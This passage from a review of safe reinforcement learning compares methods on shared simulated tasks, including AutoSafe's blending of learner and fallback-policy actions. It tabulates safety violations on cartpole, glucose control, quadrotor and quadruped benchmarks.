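### Comparisons on the same tasks

The best way around these problems is to run the methods on the same tasks with the same counting rules. Tomilin and colleagues did this for seven safe reinforcement learning methods and one method that ignores costs. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, normally with ten runs per setting, and no method was best across all the tasks. The comparison is fairly independent, since only one of the methods, a simple one that subtracts costs from the reward, comes from earlier work by some of the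 same people. But all seven safe methods learn from a cost signal, so the comparison can't show what a map, a fallback policy or a mentor would add.

Comparisons between methods that make different assumptions tend to come from people testing their own method. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares safety filters with constrained reinforcement learning on Safety Gymnasium, with five runs each and the same number of training steps per run. Policies trained with a filter earned at least as much reward as the others. The filters were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so a full count of failures would have to include failures from that training.

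A broader comparison comes from Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with that of a fallback policy:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary, where the fallback has full control. The rising weight also reduces random exploration near the boundary. At λ = 0.8, the learner's random variation is a fifth of its usual size.

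AutoSafe and seven other methods were tested on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average number of violations for most of them.

| Method | Safety knowledge | Pole on a cart | Blood glucose control | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | Cost signal | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | Barrier function | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
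| Residual | Safe policy, with a learned correction | 16 | 48 | 1,259 | 523 |
| SimplexRL | Safe policy and its safe region, with abrupt switching | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | The same, with gradual blending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods that combined a safe policy with a known safe region had by far the fewest violations. A safe policy alone was less reliable. In the residual method, for example, the learned correction can override the safe action. A barrier function didn't guarantee safety either. On the quadruped, the filter that used one had about nine times as many violations as SAC, which used no safety information.

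The Lagrangian method's count on the quadrotor is so high that the totals probably include every time step outside the safe limits, not just separate accidents. The totals are therefore a poor estimate of how many drones each method would have destroyed.

On the quadrotor, AutoSafe's return was 741, SimplexRL's was 18 and SAC's was 0.6. Cao and colleagues attribute SimplexRL's difficulties to abrupt switching, which disrupts learning. SAC has no switching, yet it learned almost nothing, so the safe policy probably gave AutoSafe a head start in learning to fly as well as protecting it.

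That policy and its safe region came from a mathematical model of each system, which someone had to build before training. SAC and the Lagrangian method didn't need such a model, and the violation counts don't reflect the work of building one.
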